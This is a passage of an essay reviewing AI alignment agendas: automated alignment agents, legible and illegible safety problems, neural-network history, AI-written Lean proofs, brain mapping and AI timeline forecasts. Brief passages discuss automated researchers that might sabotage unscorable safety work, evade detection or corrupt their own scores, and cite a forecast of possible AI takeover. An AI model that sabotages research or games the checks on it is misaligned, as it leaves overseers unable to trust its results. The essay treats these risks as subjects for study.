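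The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so benefits from luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's abilities. Thirty new runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. That result is more interesting, though both groups of agents had read the same literature and so had already seen human ideas. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly through methods once people have built the tests, and weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people do.

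In a further experiment, an agent based on a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on the behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The agent was trying to raise the audit score, whereas the main study used the audit as an independent check, so the result could overstate how much the model's behaviour improved in general.

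These scores cover only failures that people have already noticed and learned to measure, so new or very rare failures have no benchmark. Others may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their agents also did not try very hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might corrupt the scores themselves.

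Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about research that can't be scored reliably. Automated researchers could sabotage such work, or could fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know that the work had failed. Even honest agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for choosing measurable failures, and the two papers are compatible. Much of agent foundations, and the writing of specifications in proof-based safety, is the kind of work that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

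### Problems that leaders cannot see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks visible progress can be a bad reason to choose a problem. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably not release an AI while it remained unsolved. A problem is illegible if they are likely to release the AI anyway because the problem is obscure or commonly overlooked.

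Dai argues that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing a catastrophe, because leaders may release a powerful system as soon as they have solved every problem they can see. For example, if the visible problems take six years to solve and a hidden one takes five, researchers will solve the hidden problem before the release. If extra funding solves the visible problems in three years, the release will come while the hidden problem is still two years from a solution. Dai thinks the best thing to do with an illegible problem is to make it legible, which he considers almost as good as solving it.

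Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists, among other problems, the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. He also believes that AI will need to be competent at philosophy before people can rely on it for safety research. In an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether this competence will lag behind AI's abilities in coding, mathematics and science. A lag would be unsurprising, because answers in those fields are often easier to check.

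Many readers doubted that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if they were shown a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these readers are right, solving legible problems makes the released system safer without bringing its release forward much. The strength of Dai's argument therefore depends on how much legible problems delay release, which probably varies between companies.

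Dai himself mentions another objection, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve legible problems to learn how to solve less legible ones. For instance, training today's models on human ratings could build the skills needed to supervise systems that people can't judge. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. That may be true, but it doesn't show that anyone could make progress on them without solving more legible problems first.

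His argument helps the unpopular agendas because it explains how they could be neglected without being wrong. If leaders overlook a problem, researchers and funders probably overlook it too. Whether an AI will keep its goals as it rewrites itself could well be a problem of this kind. But an imaginary problem is just as hard to demonstrate as a real one that people have overlooked, so the difficulty of demonstrating a problem is no evidence that it matters.

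A funder could pay for work that makes the problem visible, such as building a small system that fails in the predicted way. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. ImageNet is a useful precedent. Researchers used the dataset, built by Fei-Fei Li's team, to show how well neural networks worked, and that probably did more for neural networks than another decade of arguments about convexity would have. The dataset would have been useful even if neural networks had done badly on it, and a good test of an alignment theory would likewise be valuable even if the theory failed.

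### Who would adopt a safety result

People who disliked neural networks adopted them because the networks outperformed their own methods. Banks saved money with cheque readers, and a company whose phones misheard a third fewer words had a better product. Koch and Peterson describe how large technology companies then invested heavily in bigger networks. These companies didn't need to be convinced that connectionism was the correct account of the mind.

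Some safety results are commercially useful in the same way. Customers dislike a model that invents facts, and no company wants an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an incoming email. Chen and colleagues list both failures. Verified software could also pay for itself if AI makes proofs cheap, since cyberattacks are expensive. Companies building brain-like AI would want it to follow instructions, so they might welcome some of Byrnes's work. But a reward function that is good enough for a product may be inadequate for a system much cleverer than its owners.

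A company can lose money on a safety measure that mostly benefits other people. Suppose a measure costs a company $200 million and reduces the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the measure is worth $1 billion to society. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the measure is worth $100 million to the company, half of what it costs. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever a company can harm many more people than it will have to compensate. A competitor that skips the measure also saves time. Competition instead favored neural networks, because anyone who refused to use them fell behind.

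Industries have often adopted safety methods after a disaster. Chip makers widely adopted formal proof after the Pentium fault, and bridge engineers had many collapses to learn from. Byrnes and Soares both fear that an AI could do irreparable damage the first time it fails. In that case, companies would have to adopt the right precaution based on an argument or a small experiment.

Even if a safety method succeeded, people could still dispute whether it had been needed. Ammann's comparison with the millennium bug illustrates this. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Sceptics could say the same if an AI company adopted a safety method and no catastrophe followed. Entrants at ImageNet could compare their scores, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the safety method.

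## What neural networks were waiting for, and how long they could wait

Backpropagation was essentially the same procedure in 2012 as in 1986. In those 26 years, researchers gained far more computing power, far more labelled data and a few better training techniques.

LeCun's digit reader of 1998 had about 60,000 adjustable weights and learned from 60,000 images of about 800 pixels each. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs of about 150,000 numbers each, nearly 4,000 times as much data. Training the 1998 network took about 1.2 trillion multiplications. It made 20 passes through the images, with about 340,000 multiplications per image for each of three steps (computing the answer, sending the error back and adjusting the weights). The 2012 network made 90 passes with about 700 million multiplications per step, so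 it needed nearly 200,000 times as many in total. Two graphics cards made for video games trained it in less than a week.

One of the better techniques dealt with a weakness in backpropagation, which multiplies the error signal at each layer by f′(z), the slope of the unit's response curve. The S-shaped curve common in 1986 has a slope of at most 1/4, so seven hidden layers could shrink the signal to 1/4⁷, about 1/16,000 of its size, unless large weights compensated. Hinton's team used a response curve that is zero for negative inputs and has a slope of 1 for positive ones, so active units pass the signal on at full strength. At each training step they also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers, which made it harder for the network to memorise its examples. Someone could have thought of both ideas in 1990, but finding out what helps a deep network is much easier when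 training one takes a week.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well but must fetch their data through a single narrow channel. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which takes a huge number of simple calculations that could all run at once.

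Connectionists had been asking for parallel machines since the early 1980s, and people built some. But the Connection Machine of 1985 was designed for the logic languages of symbolic AI, and its maker went bankrupt after DARPA's money ran out. Later chips designed for neural networks needed custom silicon and had no mass market to pay for it. Graphics processors had a mass market among gamers and film animators, and in the 2000s researchers discovered that they were also good at training neural networks. Hooker compares two teams that trained networks to recognise cats. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later another team used two processor cores and four graphics processors.

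Hooker goes slightly too far when she says that training networks of several layers "simply wasn't possible" on ordinary processors, since LeCun's cheque reader had several layers. Her main point holds for networks as large as the one that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It also explains why waiting cost supporters of neural networks little. Gamers paid for the chips, strangers had posted the photographs online, and supporters only had to keep a few people employed until both were available. Their own attempts to supply the computing power with custom chips mostly failed.

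Anyone could blame a failed idea on the hardware lottery, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Those who defend an alignment agenda this way should therefore be able to name the ingredient it lacks and say who is already funding it. There may also be useful work to do before that ingredient arrives. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which draws lessons from the history of language research, advises researchers to anticipate new hardware and develop algorithms for it before it is widely available.

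### AI that does mathematics

AI that does mathematics is the best candidate for what proof-based safety and agent foundations lack. AI companies are building it for their own reasons.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 families of results, from a model it had not released. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of the problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how hard the other 91 per cent were, because the company has not published the model's failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should publish them.

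Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42 per cent of main results have such a proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third. The rest need human checking, and some have already failed it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error ruined the argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable. Some manuscripts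 are barely readable, and one mathematician called several of them AI garbage.

Progress in translating existing proofs into Lean matters more for safety. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks, but the translations were full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. Quanta Magazine reports that by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. The people who verified the CompCert compiler wrote about 17,000 lines of proof per person per year, so 13 million lines would have taken them nearly 800 person-years. AI-written proofs are probably much longer than they need to be, so the real saving is smaller, though still enormous. If AI becomes as good at proving software correct, most of the labor that kept formal verification out of industry will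 disappear.

Any laboratory could buy a gaming card in 2010, but OpenAI's strongest mathematical model is private. The panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, warning that this could leave the rest of the field behind. Access may turn out to be a minor problem, since *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. Independent experts were also satisfied with several large formalisations by the start-up Axiom Math.

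### Proofs and definitions

A proof checker cannot tell whether a statement is the one people wanted, and OpenAI's results show that this can cause trouble even in pure mathematics. In September its model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof that ran without errors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues then showed that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

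In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. A critic objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem does not accept the weak kind of existence that the Lean code establishes unless the proof also shows further properties, which this one does not. The critic is openly hostile to OpenAI's publicity, but anyone can check the objection against the published wording of the problem. If the objection is right, a computer has checked a correct proof of less than the announcement implied.

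Mathematicians had carefully stated both problems before any AI attempted them. A safety specification for a hospital or a power company would start from a much vaguer idea of what people want, so it should more often fail to match what they want. Researchers in agent foundations have yet to settle what their central terms mean. Once Garrabrant and his colleagues thought of judging beliefs by whether a trader could profit from them without limit, they could prove their theorem largely with known mathematics. An AI given this criterion might well have found a proof, but it is less clear that an AI asked for "a good theory of uncertain belief" would have proposed the criterion.

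The benefit of faster proofs depends on how much of the work is proving. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If AI proves theorems a hundred times faster than people do, a software project that is 90 per cent proof goes about 9 times faster. An agent foundations researcher who spends only 30 per cent of her time on proofs would work about 1.4 times faster, however good the AI becomes at proving. These shares are guesses, but they suggest that AI mathematics is what verified software has lacked and would help agent foundations, as now practised, only modestly.

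AI could help with definitions indirectly. Working out the consequences of a proposed definition of an agent can take a researcher months. If an AI could prove the consequences or find a counterexample overnight, she could discard bad definitions much sooner. It could also check whether two rival definitions are equivalent, which is how mathematicians became confident that they had the right concept of computation. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, because the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubt anyone at the company had thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked. In pure mathematics, a strange question can be interesting for its own sake, but a definition of agency is useful for safety only if it fits the AI systems that people build.

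### Data about the brain

Byrnes's work on human social instincts depends more on facts about the brain than on theorems. Governments and medical charities already pay for research into those facts, so his agenda, too, gets something it needs from outsiders. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 500 million synapses. The human brain has roughly 200,000 times as many synapses, but Byrnes mainly needs the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he might learn a good deal from those of a mouse.

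Data alone may not be enough. Biologists published the wiring diagram of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, the year of the backpropagation paper, and forty years later nobody can reliably predict the worm's behaviour from it. A method for learning from ImageNet had existed for decades when the dataset appeared, but there is no established way to turn a wiring diagram into a reward function. Maps of the cortex could also help the people Byrnes hopes will fail.

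Today's chips could slow down brain-like AI, because chipmakers design them for the operations that current neural networks use. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. A brain-like algorithm could have the same problem, which would give Byrnes more time to prepare.

### How much time is left

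Supporters of neural networks waited 54 years from the perceptron's announcement to the 2012 ImageNet result, and 26 years from the backpropagation paper. If alignment researchers are right about the danger, they face a deadline that supporters of neural networks did not. The shortest forecasts of the time until advanced AI have recently become much shorter.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts about once a quarter. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)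 shortened them much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had thought there was only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

They changed their minds because of a report from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the report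 that bears most on whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* he also reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws the opposite conclusion from workplace data. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of research task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam gives no date for advanced AI, but Byrnes gives 5 to 25 years, which allows much more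 time than the November forecast.

Naam and METR could both be right, because AI might double a company's rate of progress through thousands of short tasks while still failing at long ones. A forecast that moves by more than a year in three months can also move back. A funder would be unwise to rely on either view alone.

### Estimating the next paradigm from the last

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten addresses people who think advanced AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is sixteen years old, so he expects its successor in about sixteen.

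In its usual form, the rule gives the chance of a new paradigm within x years as x/(a + x), where a is the age of the present one. The chance reaches 25 per cent when x is a third of a, which is three years for the transformer and about five for deep learning. Alexander concludes that even people who insist that AI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three to five years. He thinks AI companies could scale up a new paradigm quickly because they already have the computing power. He treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

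The history of neural networks shows how little the rule excludes. Someone using it in 1969, eleven years after the perceptron, would have expected the next big advance around 1980, but it came in 1986. Someone using it in 2007, 21 years after the backpropagation paper, would have expected the next one around 2028, but it came in 2012. The rule gave a 61 per cent chance of the first advance by 1986 and a 19 per cent chance of the second by 2012, so neither case refutes it, and almost no outcome could.

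The expected wait also depends heavily on which advance counts as the most recent. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the chain-of-thought methods of 2024, which let a model reason at length before it answers. The median wait is two years counting from those methods, but 59 years counting from the multi-layer perceptron, which he dates to 1967. The next advance may also not be the one AGI needs, and it may not run well on existing chips, which would slow the rapid scaling that Alexander expects.

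Some readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed what the next paradigm would have to supply. One cited Byrnes's argument that a system trained by imitation can't become a continual learner, one that keeps learning from experience after its release. Another replied that developers already train language models by other methods as well as imitation, and have little reason to build continual learning while they replace their models every few months. Alexander's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within a few years helps Byrnes's case, because a chance that high is a strong reason to prepare for one.

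### Three, ten or twenty-five years

The table shows what the two rough calculations imply if advanced AI is 3, 10 or 25 years away. The first two rows use Lindy's law. The last two show how many years' worth of agent foundations research, at its old pace, could be done in that time if AI help starts now. The lower figures assume that only proofs get faster, and the higher figures assume that AI also makes choosing definitions ten times faster.

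| | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new paradigm as big as the transformer | 25% | 53% | 74% |
| Chance of a new paradigm as big as deep learning | 16% | 38% | 61% |
| Years of theory, if AI speeds up only proofs | 4 | 14 | 36 |
| Years of theory, if AI also speeds up definitions | 41 | 137 | 342 |

Soares guessed that the field would need a century at its old pace. AI labour could cut that to about seven years, but only if AI is good at choosing definitions, the ability with the least evidence behind it. If AI speeds up only proofs, even 25 years is too short. Supporters who answer short forecasts by pointing to AI labour are therefore assuming it will be good at choosing definitions. They must also answer Soares's objection that AI will speed up the building of AI before it helps with alignment.

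If advanced AI is three years away, it will probably be a language model or something close to it, and verified software is the most worthwhile of the three agendas. ARIA's programme should produce results by late 2027, and easily produced proofs could secure the computers that hold powerful models. Byrnes's work would matter only in the minority of cases where a new paradigm arrives that soon, and three years is very little time for neuroscience. In agent foundations, the most useful work would probably be writing down open questions precisely enough to hand to an AI, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* suggests researchers do for future chips.

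If the field has ten years, a new paradigm as big as the transformer is about as likely as not, so Byrnes's preparations are a reasonable use of some of its money. Researchers could try proof-based safety on power grids and medical devices and learn how often their specifications are wrong. They could also find out whether AI helps with definitions. If it doesn't, the case for agent foundations becomes much weaker.

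A 25-year wait would be almost as long as the one between backpropagation and ImageNet, and all three agendas would benefit from it. Mainstream techniques fitted to today's models could be obsolete by then, so work that doesn't depend on one kind of AI would gain most. A funder who thinks such a long wait is unlikely can still include it in the calculation. If a project has a 2 per cent chance of success given 25 years and no chance otherwise, and there is a 20 per cent chance of having 25 years, its overall chance of success is 0.4 per cent. Success must then be worth 250 times the cost to justify the funding, compared with 50 times if the 25 years were certain.

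If advanced AI is 25 years away, a funder can wait ten years, see that it has not arrived, and pay for the slow work then. This is a good objection to funding that work now, but it fails if the people who know the subject leave in the meantime, as they did in the 1960s. These points support paying a few salaries continuously and holding back larger sums until there are signs that more time remains.

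Governments or companies could also create that time. The November forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, and Mowshowitz agrees that a pause would push the dates back. A five-year pause that began three years before advanced AI would leave eight years instead of three. At the lower rate in the table, agent foundations would gain seven more years' worth of theory, which is still far short of a century. Byrnes would gain five years for neuroscience, provided the pause also covered people working on brain-like AI. A pause that restricted only the largest training runs might not cover them, because he expects brain-like AI to need very little computing power.
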